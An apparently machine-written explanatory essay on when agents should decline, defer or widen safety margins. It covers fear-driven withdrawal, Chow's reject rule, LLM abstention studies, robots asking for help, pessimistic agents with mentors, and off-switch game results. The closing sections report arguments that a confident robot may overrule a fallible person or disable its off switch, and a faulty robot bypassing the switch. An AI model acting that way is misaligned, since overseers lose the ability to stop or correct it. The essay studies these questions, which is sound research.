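In tasks that allow declining, a mistake usually means a short wait. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024) instead study choices that can hurt, in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*. They propose that two systems compete for control. One learns which actions have the best overall results, counting both rewards and punishments. The other learns only where punishment is likely and responds with an urge to withdraw, which psychologists call a Pavlovian response.

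The model scores each action $a$ as

$$(1-\omega)\,Q(a) + \omega F(a),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected overall result and $\omega$ is the influence of fear, between 0 and 1. $F(a)$ is the expected punishment if $a$ is a withdrawal and zero otherwise, so fear makes withdrawing more attractive. The agent sets $\omega$ from a running average of its surprises:

$$\Omega_{\text{next}} = h|\delta| + (1-h)\,\Omega, \qquad \omega = \min(\kappa\Omega,\,1).$$

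Here $\delta$ is the difference between what the agent expected and what happened, $h$ sets how fast the average changes, and $\kappa$ converts that average into fear. This has the same form as the error-driven rule for co-contraction, in which each error raises caution and caution otherwise fades. In the main simulation $h$ is 0.06, so the average halves after about 11 steps without surprises.

In that simulation, an agent crosses a grid to reach a reward of 1, and painful squares each subtract 0.1. With $\omega$ fixed at 0.5, the agent suffered less pain than at 0.1 but took more steps. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures, because fear kept it from the goal and it kept wandering into painful squares. When surprise set the influence of fear, the agent suffered almost as little pain as at 0.5 and took far fewer steps.

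There is reason to discount this result a little, because Mahajan and colleagues tuned the flexible rule to each grid but used only three fixed values in the main comparison. The flexible $\omega$ settled at 0.42, so a fixed value of about 0.4 would have been a fairer comparison. The flexible $\omega$ stayed that high because one move in ten went sideways at random, and the running average doesn't distinguish permanent randomness from ignorance that the agent could remove by learning.

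Mahajan and colleagues then tested 28 people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared in one of four colours and the participant either touched it or pulled their hand back. The wrong choice was more likely to bring a painful electric shock, except with two of the colours in the first half of the session, when either choice brought a shock half the time. In the second half, the right choice avoided a shock 80% of the time for every colour.

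Participants received 89 shocks on average. Guessing would have led to about 120, and perfect choices to about 66 if the colours were equally common. Direct measures of people's choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect of fear. The support for the theory comes from comparing models. A model in which the influence of fear changed with surprise fitted both choices and reaction times better than one in which it stayed constant. However, uncertainty only fell during the session, so anything else that faded with time, such as alarm at the first few shocks, could also explain why the flexible model fitted better. Mahajan and colleagues accept that a stricter test would also make some colours less predictable as the session went on.

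The eLife reviews of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* range from enthusiastic to doubtful. The editors called the main conclusion convincing. One reviewer objected that a single learner that weighed punishment more heavily might behave just as safely, and that the simulations didn't include one. Mahajan and colleagues conceded that this was possible and said they weren't arguing that a separate fear system was necessary. The same reviewer found the task artificial, since few people would touch a stinging jellyfish dozens of times, and pulling a hand away from one doesn't normally cause a sting. Another reviewer thought the human testing was limited but sufficient to show that the model could describe behaviour in one task. This reviewer also pointed out that the simulated agent had to encounter a lot of danger in training to acquire its withdrawal responses, although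 animals might acquire theirs through evolution.

The mechanism limits accumulated pain but not sudden destruction, which is the doubtful reviewer's most serious point for anyone who wants to copy it. A large enough reward could still lead the agent to make a fatal choice. The running average also starts at zero in the grid simulations, so fear has no effect until something has surprised the agent.

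### When uncertainty makes exploring worthwhile

Uncertainty can also lead an animal to seek information. In a common test for great apes, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, and the ape can bend down and look through them before choosing. Subias and colleagues report that apes look more often when they haven't seen where the food went. When looking takes more effort, they look less if they already know where the food is, but keep looking if they don't.

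Looking makes sense for the ape because it is safe and will settle the question. Natua had no way to hear the tone again, and so his best response to a hard trial was to leave it. Often, though, an animal can find out only by taking the risk itself. Suppose a forager has a familiar food worth 1 unit a day and comes across an unknown berry. If the berry is good, which has probability $p$, it will provide 1.2 units a day for the $N$ days the forager has left. If it is bad, the forager falls ill and loses the equivalent of 5 units. On average, trying the berry is worthwhile if

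$$0.2Np > 5(1-p).$$

If a bad berry is deadly, a forager that eats one loses all $N$ units of future food, and the condition becomes $0.2Np > N(1-p)$. The table shows the probability of a good berry above which the forager should try it.

| Days left | If a bad berry causes illness | If a bad berry kills |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 83% |
| 100 | 20% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 83% |

A longer future gives a forager more time to benefit from a discovery, which favours exploring if the forager can recover from a mistake. But if a mistake is fatal, the forager also has more to lose, and the two effects cancel. Mahajan and colleagues point out that most solutions to the exploration problem, including those for artificial agents, let later gains make up for early losses. This fails if the damage becomes too great to repair or the agent dies before it can benefit.

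Real animals do seem to weigh rewards and risks. Whether the apes look depends on the quality of the reward, the risk of a mistake and the effort involved. *Economic and Social Modulations of Innate Decision-Making in Mice* reports that defensive choices vary with the strength of a threat and the value of a reward, although eLife's editors judged the evidence incomplete.

An agent that stays away also can't discover that it was wrong to do so, a drawback that the forager's calculation leaves out. Mahajan and colleagues simulated a maze with a small reward on one side and a reward ten times larger behind painful squares on the other. Agents with a strong, constant fear rarely reached the larger reward, so they learned little about its value. eLife's *Inflexible anxieties* suggests that the difficulty for people with anxiety or chronic pain may lie in reducing fear once a situation has become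 predictable. For example, someone who stops moving a painful back may never find out that they could now move it without pain.

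## Rules that turn confidence into abstention, deferral or a wider safety margin

The dolphin and the monkeys had to learn from experience when declining was worthwhile, but a designer can calculate it if they know the chance of a right answer and how good or bad each outcome would be. C. K. Chow published the calculation in 1957 for pattern recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows how the error rate falls as such a system rejects more cases.

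### The cost of a mistake and the cost of declining

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs $L$ and abstaining costs $a$. If the agent's best answer has a chance $p$ of being right, answering costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Abstaining is cheaper when $(1-p)L > a$, or

$$p < 1 - \frac{a}{L}.$$

If a wrong answer has a loss of $L = 10$ and abstaining has a loss of $a = 1$, the agent's threshold for answering is a 0.9 probability of being right. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss from abstaining, so the agent should give it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. It is 0.99 if the loss from a mistake is 100 times the loss from abstaining, and 0.5 if it is twice as large.

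The same rule can correct exam-style tests that reward language models for guessing. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyses a scoring scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering is at least as good as abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is at least $t$. When $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the scores are those of the example above with one point added to every outcome. The usual exam has $t = 0$, so a wrong answer loses nothing.

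*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general rule for cases where some mistakes are worse than others. The classifier should choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, and abstain if that loss is greater than the loss from abstaining. Suppose a program is 95% sure a mushroom is edible. Calling a poisonous mushroom edible has a loss of 100, throwing away an edible one has a loss of 1, and asking an expert has a loss of 2. Answering "edible" then has an expected loss of 5 and answering "poisonous" an expected loss of 0.95, so the program should answer "poisonous" even though the mushroom is probably edible. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) has a version of Chow's rule in which the loss from abstaining can vary from case to case, as it might if the expert were harder to reach at night.

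### What happens when the confidence is wrong

Chow's rule needs the true chance of being right, but an agent has only its own estimate. With the penalties above, a model that reports 0.95 confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time will answer, for an expected penalty of 2, when abstaining would incur a penalty of 1. A model that reports 0.8 confidence in answers that are right 95% of the time will abstain, for a penalty of 1, when answering would incur an expected penalty of 0.5. Overconfidence can add up to 9 to the penalty on a question, while underconfidence can add at most 1.

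Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* with Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions, and a filter released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold. A right answer scored one minus the threshold, and a wrong answer lost points equal to the threshold, so answering was again worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeded the threshold. The table averages the results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

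| Estimate used by the filter | Questions answered | Errors among those answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, unadjusted | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| The model's own, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| A separately trained checker's | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| None (always abstain) | 0% | – | 0 |

With its unadjusted confidence, the model did worse than if it had never answered. Recalibrating the scores on 500 other questions fixed that, but at the 0.85 threshold the filter then released only two of the 2,000 answers. Terven and colleagues trained the checker, a copy of the model, to predict whether an answer was right. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence scores did, with an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.78, so it could release more answers with fewer mistakes.

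The improvement helped less on a different set of questions. Without recalibration, 43% of the answers the checker released were wrong, and its average score of −0.012 was again worse than always abstaining. Some of the answers counted as wrong were correct, because the grading required an exact match with a reference answer. When a person reviewed a sample and Terven and colleagues applied the corrections, the score rose to −0.004, too close to zero to show whether answering was better than abstaining.

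### Answering fewer questions to make fewer mistakes

Chow's rule also requires a price for abstaining, and this can be hard to set when, for instance, mistakes cost money and refusals cost goodwill. A designer can instead fix the highest acceptable error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases to answer and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that all of these problems have the same kind of solution: a threshold on the expected cost of answering. (If many cases fall exactly on the threshold, the agent may have to choose among them at random.)

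Researchers call this approach selective prediction and measure it by coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Either number can mislead on its own. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Of all the questions asked, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at knowing when to abstain. The second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed.

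How much accuracy a system gains by abstaining depends on how well its confidence ranks the cases. Suppose a model would get 80 out of 100 questions right. If its confidence put every right answer above every wrong one, it could answer 80 questions without a mistake, or 90 with ten mistakes. If the ranking were random, the error rate would stay at about 20% however many questions the model declined. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, attribute the gap in accuracy between a real system and one with perfect ranking to poor ranking, randomness in the outcomes, a model too limited for the task, small samples and distribution shift.

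A confidence score that ranks answers better can let a model answer many more questions at the same error rate. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small language model limited to a 10% error rate could answer only 0.9% of a set of science questions. It could answer 46.3% when the confidence score came from the model checking its own answers. On questions designed around common misconceptions, this check helped much less, and a simpler score did better.

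Zhang and colleagues also examine whether to apply the threshold outside the model, as in these examples, or train the model to abstain. Training for abstention reduced errors at the same coverage, but they found that the improvement came from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. Before this training, the model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the trained model declined, and 84.6% of those that a good external filter declined. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a filter afterwards. At the same coverage, this gave average error rates 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three methods that train models to abstain.

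An external threshold also remains adjustable, so a hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different settings. Training, by contrast, tends to fix how often a model abstains. Terven and colleagues trained models on varying penalties and stated the threshold in the prompt, but raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about two percentage points, possibly because this kind of training compares several responses to the same question. If all of them are answers rather than abstentions, a higher penalty lowers every score equally and the comparison doesn't change. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews other studies in which models responded weakly, or hardly at all, to the penalty in their instructions.

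### Deferring to someone who may also be wrong

Chow's rule charges a fixed cost for abstaining, whatever the case. When an agent passes the case to a person, the real cost depends on whether the person gets it right. If the agent is right with probability $p$, the person is right with probability $q$ and asking costs $c$, deferring is better when

$$c + (1-q)L < (1-p)L, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q - p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

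Learning to defer means learning this comparison from data. The table applies it to a hypothetical program that reads medical scans, with $L = 10$ and $c = 1$, so the program defers only if the person is at least ten percentage points more likely to be right.

| Case | Program right | Person right | Cost if the program decides | Cost if the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan, common disease | 97% | 98% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
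| Clear scan, disease new to the program | 60% | 95% | 4 | 1.5 |
| Blurred scan | 60% | 65% | 4 | 4.5 |

A threshold on the program's confidence would treat the last two cases alike. The person knows the disease that is new to the program, so deferring that case more than halves the expected loss. Blur affects both the person and the program, so deferring the blurred scan only adds the penalty for asking. Taking another scan would probably be better. If the person were always right, $q$ would be 1 and the rule would reduce to Chow's threshold of 0.9.

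To apply the full rule, the designer needs to know how well the person does on different kinds of cases, which takes a lot of data. Many systems instead use only the agent's own uncertainty. In Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues' *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model doing a multi-step task passes its least certain decisions to a larger model, and it matched the larger model's results by passing on about 15% of its decisions. This shortcut is reasonable when the second party is better at almost everything, but it can waste effort when both parties find the same cases hard.

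### A robot that asks when more than one option remains

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built KnowNo, a system for robots that receive ambiguous instructions, such as "put the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers that has a known chance of including the right one.

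In KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, that the right step isn't on the list. The model scores each option from 0 to 1, and KnowNo keeps those that reach a cut-off. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. For example, if the cut-off is 0.1 and an instruction doesn't say which of two bowls to use, the robot would ask when the plastic bowl scores 0.6 and the metal one 0.3. If the instruction had mentioned the plastic bowl and only that option reached the cut-off, with a score of 0.95, the robot would go ahead.

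The cut-off comes from example situations in which people have labelled the right option. Suppose there are 400 examples and the robot should succeed at least 85% of the time. The designer ranks the scores that the model gave to the right options and takes the 341st highest as the cut-off. If a new situation comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its right option is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 401. The chance that it is among the top 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. In general, if $C$ is the set of remaining options, $y$ the right option and $\epsilon$ the acceptable failure rate,

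$$\Pr(y \in C) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

This probability averages over possible sets of examples as well as new situations, but a designer normally collects one set and reuses it. KnowNo therefore adjusts the cut-off so that, with 99% probability over the draw of examples, the success rate in new situations is at least $1-\epsilon$.

The guarantee requires the new situations to be independent draws from the same distribution as the examples. The person must also choose correctly when the right option is in the set, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. The model's scores don't have to be accurate, because poor scores make the robot ask for help more often but don't lower its success rate. In the kitchen tasks, with a target of 85%, the robot using Google's PaLM 2 had the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it was right in 62%. GPT-3.5, which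 tended to favour the options labelled D and E whatever they were, also reached 87% in a test without the physical robot, but needed help in 86% of trials.

An average success rate can hide failures in a particular kind of situation. A robot that always fails on the one instruction in ten that involves a microwave, and succeeds on 95% of the rest, still succeeds 85.5% of the time. The guarantee also counts tasks where a person helped. If the robot asks for help in two thirds of tasks and fails in 15% of all tasks, up to 45% of the tasks it does alone could go wrong. A designer who needs reliable unsupervised actions has to measure their error rate separately.

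KnowNo can extend the guarantee to tasks with several steps by ranking each example task according to its correct step with the lowest score. Calibrating each step separately isn't enough, because Lin and colleagues show that this doesn't calibrate confidence in the whole task. With a target of 75%, a robot arm sorting toy food completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at least once in 92% of tasks.

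Later work has tried to reduce this dependence on people. Piatrashyn and colleagues note that KnowNo can defer only to a person and has to score every possible action, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. Their system is fully automatic and calls a larger model instead of a person. However, they set its threshold to reach a target number of these calls rather than a target success rate, so they give up KnowNo's guarantee.

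### A margin that widens when predictions fail

A drone crossing a room where someone is walking can choose among paths that pass at different distances from the person. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, make the safety margin depend on how well the robot is currently predicting the person. Adjusting the margin this way is more like how people adjust their grip than like deciding whether to act or abstain.

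The robot assumes that the person wants to reach a known place. Each move $u$ the person might make has a value $Q(u)$, which is higher for moves that take them there directly. The predicted probability of the move is

$$P(u \mid \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(u')}}.$$

When $\beta$ is zero, every move is equally likely, and when it is large, the person almost always makes the most direct one. Other researchers read $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model, because a person who departs from the predicted path may have a good reason that the robot doesn't know about.

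The drone keeps a weight for each of about ten values of $\beta$. After every move, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that move under the corresponding value, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It also lets the weights drift slowly back towards equality, so old observations count for less. To plan its path, it combines the predictions using these weights and rejects any point where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. A fixed allowance covers the furthest the drone could stray from its plan.

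To see how the margin responds in a simplified case, suppose $\beta$ can be only 0 or 3, and the person can move straight ahead, sideways or back, with values of 0, −1 and −2. The confident model gives a straight step a probability of 95% and a sideways step 5%, while the unconfident model gives each move a third. The confident model predicts the person's sideways position a few seconds ahead with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the unconfident one with 0.5 metres. The drone passes on one side, at the distance where the person has a 1% chance of straying into its path.

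| What the person has done | Weight on the unconfident model | Distance the drone keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 1.03 m |
| One straight step | 26% | 0.88 m |
| Three straight steps | 4% | 0.36 m |
| Then one sideways step | 23% | 0.86 m |
| Then a second sideways step | 68% | 1.09 m |
| Then a third | 94% | 1.15 m |

A single unexpected step more than doubles the margin because, with a 1% limit on collisions, even a small chance that the confident model is wrong matters a great deal. Further unexpected steps add little, so the margin rises steeply and then levels off, like the stiffness curve of Berret and colleagues. If the drone had only one model and estimated its standard deviation, the margin would be a fixed multiple of that standard deviation, as it is for grip force.

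Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the version that adjusted its confidence with two others, one always confident and one never confident, and therefore always cautious. When people walked straight to the expected place, all three did about equally well. When people walked round a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adjusting version stayed further away from them than either of the others and finished sooner. When people headed for an unexpected place, it stayed about as far from them as the others did but was several seconds faster.

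Because these were recordings, nobody could react to the drone. The 1% limit can also allow a total risk above 1%, because the planner uses the collision probability at the single riskiest moment as an estimate for the whole path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic. If a path had ten moments with a 1% risk and the risks were independent, the total would be nearly 10%. The real figure should be lower, because the risks at neighbouring moments overlap heavily and the drone keeps replanning as the person moves.

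### Choosing between a threshold and a margin

An agent that can only act or not act has to use a threshold. A small error in its estimate can flip a decision near the threshold, but this adds little to the expected loss. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9, an agent that answers when its true chance of being right is 0.88 has an expected loss of 1.2, compared with 1 for abstaining. Large errors do more harm, such as confidence of 0.95 in an answer that has only an even chance of being right. The main drawback of a threshold is that the agent leaves some work undone or passes it on to someone else.

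A graded response is possible only if a little more caution gives a little more protection, as it does with distance, speed and grip force. A margin usually lets the agent continue its task, but it requires longer paths or extra effort even when nothing goes wrong. Some answers can also be graded. A language model that is uncertain about a birthday may still be able to give the correct year, and giving only the year makes an error less likely without withholding the whole answer. KnowNo's set of options also grows with uncertainty, so a person may have to choose from two options or five, although the decision to ask still depends on a threshold.

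Many agents need both, because the required margin can exceed the space available. The drone in the example above can keep 0.36 metres from a person in a narrow corridor but may not have room to keep 1.15 metres. If it doesn't, it has to wait or turn back.

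## Artificial agents that assume the worst and ask for help

The drone's designers knew which accident they wanted to prevent, but an agent with a wider range of actions could fail in ways that nobody has thought to list. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious about anything new, so its designers don't have to define "bad". The agent can also hand control to a mentor, either a person or an existing program that the designers trust.

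### Choosing for the worst plausible world

The agent is a reinforcement learner. It receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It starts with many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. The agent weights each model by its credibility and updates the weights after every observation.

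To choose an action, the agent ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. This fraction sets how pessimistic the agent is. For each policy, or complete plan of action, the agent then finds the lowest expected reward in any of the selected models. It follows the policy for which this worst case is best:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

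$\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of selected models and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$.

Suppose a delivery robot knows a route worth 0.6 and could instead cut through a building site. The shortcut is worth 0.9 in model A, 0.8 in model B and 0 in model C, where the robot falls into a pit. The table shows what the robot does with $\beta = 0.95$ as it becomes more confident in model A.

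| Weights of A, B and C | Models selected | Worst value of the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | A, B, C | 0 | Known route |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | A, B | 0.8 | Shortcut |
| 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | A | 0.9 | Shortcut |

A robot that averaged over the models would take the shortcut in every row. The pessimistic robot is more cautious when its beliefs are more spread out, because it then needs more models to reach 95%. But its caution changes in jumps, because model C determines the robot's choice as long as it is in the set, however small its weight, and has no influence once it drops out. With $\beta = 0.99$, the robot in the second row would go back to the known route.

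*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the same kind of rule, but does so because the agent has no good basis for averaging over the possibilities in the set.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so a pessimistic agent needs a mentor to show it what else is possible. To decide whether to hand over control, Cohen and Hutter's agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by their credibility. It calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world and compares it with its own worst-case reward. If the mentor's reward is higher by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the next action.

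In the first row of the table, the robot might draw model A and a mentor who would take the shortcut. This gives 0.9 for the mentor and 0.6 for the robot. If the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the robot hands over to the mentor 15% of the time. It always hands over when its own worst case is 0, because every option could then be disastrous.

### What the pessimistic agent guarantees

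Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's collection includes the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

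The safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. For an event $E$, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

Here $w$ is the initial weight of the true world, and $c$ is the weight, relative to the true world, of an imaginary rival. The rival is identical to the true world until $E$ happens and gives no reward from then on. Until $E$ happens, both worlds produce the same observations, so their relative weight doesn't change. If $\beta$ is high enough, the rival stays in the selected set, and the worst-case value of causing $E$ is zero. The agent will then do something else or call the mentor.

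The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, because the agent's collection includes the rival world as long as $E$ is simple enough to compute. The mentor doesn't have to recognise the danger either, as long as the mentor wouldn't cause it.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true world starts with a weight of 1% and the rival with 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true world gains weight.

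The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events. A care robot that had never called an ambulance would probably leave the first call to its mentor. Once the mentor had made that call, the guarantee would no longer cover ambulance calls, including unnecessary ones.

The agent is an idealisation because it would have to update and compare an enormous range of world-models, which is feasible only if the range is very simple. The performance results also describe the agent's behaviour in the limit and don't include how long it takes to get there.

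Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a very large loss, $-L$, is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it expects that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step and considers a new scheme that would earn either 1 per step or the worst possible reward forever. If the worst reward is 0, the scheme is worth trying when the chance of disaster is below 10%. If the worst reward is $-100$, the chance has to be below 0.1%.

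This agent calls a mentor when the value it expects falls to $-1$ or below. It also randomly starts a period of mentor control, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove how fast its performance catches up with its best mentor's, which wasn't possible in the earlier work. But the agent still relies on a prior over all computable worlds that no computer can calculate exactly.

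Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, proposes a rougher form of pessimism in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*. He pictures a plan as a combination of many small ideas, each with its own predicted reward. If the parts of a plan score 9, 8 and $-5$, an agent that averages them gets 4 and favors the plan. Byrnes suggests using the minimum instead, which gives every part a veto. He says he doesn't know how to set the threshold. If the mechanism is too sensitive, the agent can't do anything, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent misses important conflicts.

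### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider agents that can't make up for a catastrophic mistake later. They multiply an agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get its overall chance, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The total risk therefore has to become small, not just the average risk per step.

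The agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

This holds even though they assume that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. They call the assumption local generalisation and write it as

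$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Here $\mu$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do in situation $x$, and $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between two situations. If $L$ is 0.1 and the situations are 0.02 apart, copying in one what the mentor did in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must judge which situations are close. Acid and water look the same to a camera, so a robot that compared only images could apply a lesson about one to the other.

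The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Suppose a driver brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, and a self-driving car has to learn that distance. Once the car has seen the driver brake at 40 metres but not at 60, it is unsure only about distances in between. If the true distance is 50 metres, obstacles appear at random anywhere up to 100 metres away, and the car asks only when unsure, it will ask on average about 14 times in the first 1,000 encounters and 5 times in the next 9,000, without making a mistake.

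An opponent who could choose each distance exactly would keep picking one inside the gap, so for classes like this, the theorem requires the situations to be somewhat spread out. Under that condition, the algorithm's shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

A follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, covers agents whose actions permanently change what they can do next. It begins with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. An agent on its own can only guess, but a mentor can show it which action to take. Under similar assumptions about learnability and transfer, the agent's average loss relative to the mentor and its rate of asking for help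 both approach zero, as before. The result doesn't require the agent to start over or to see the same situation twice.

The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If a situation has $n$ independent features, the bound on the total loss grows roughly as the number of steps raised to the power $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$. Halving the bound on the average loss takes 16 times as many steps when there is one feature and about four million times as many when there are ten. The theorem proves that an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient, but not that a robot with a camera could do so within its working life.

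### Deferring because the goal is uncertain

The agents described so far know what they should maximise but are unsure how the world works. An agent can also be unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

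Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth $7 - 6 = 1$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 7. If the person is wrong a fifth of the time, deferring is worth $0.8 \times 7 - 0.2 \times 6 = 4.4$. If the person guesses at random, deferring is worth only 0.5. The table adds two cases in which the robot is more confident.

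| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Perfect judge | Judge who errs a fifth of the time | Judge who guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 4.25 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 4.85 |

Deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than acting on its own for a robot, but a confident robot has good reason to overrule a judge who makes mistakes. It should defer if the judge is right more than about 54% of the time in the first row, 90% in the second and 98% in the third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it.

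The benefit of deferring is almost nothing when the robot is only slightly uncertain and then grows quickly, whereas the best stiffness of an arm rises steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10, and the judge is perfect. Deferring adds 0.04 to the expected value if the standard deviation is 5, 0.8 if it is 10 and 4 if it is 20. If asking takes even a little of the person's time, a robot with small doubts should therefore go ahead without asking.

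*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot may have reason to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each of them sees only part of the situation. For example, a robot that can see a fire may have reason to act without waiting for someone who can't see it.

### When the agent is confidently wrong

The main objection to this approach is that the benefit disappears if the agent is confidently wrong about what people want. Suppose the action is good 70% of the time, but the robot believes the figure is 99%, and the judge is wrong a fifth of the time. The robot expects 9.7 from acting and 7.9 from deferring, so it acts. It actually earns 1 on average, whereas deferring would have earned 4.4.

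*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a small game to show that a programming error can do more damage. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which, and gives instructions accordingly. In a tenth of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. It values the other risky outcome at +2, so it prefers the risky action to the safe one or to stopping, whatever it believes about the person and whatever the person orders. More information about the person doesn't help, because the error is in how the robot values the outcomes.

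The disaster happens in 5% of games and lowers the average by 2.5 points, while all other outcomes together can raise it by at most 1.45. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the off switch, the person can average 0.9 points by always asking for the safe action and stopping any robot that does otherwise. But a faulty robot will bypass the point where the switch works if it finds a way to, and the average is then negative again.

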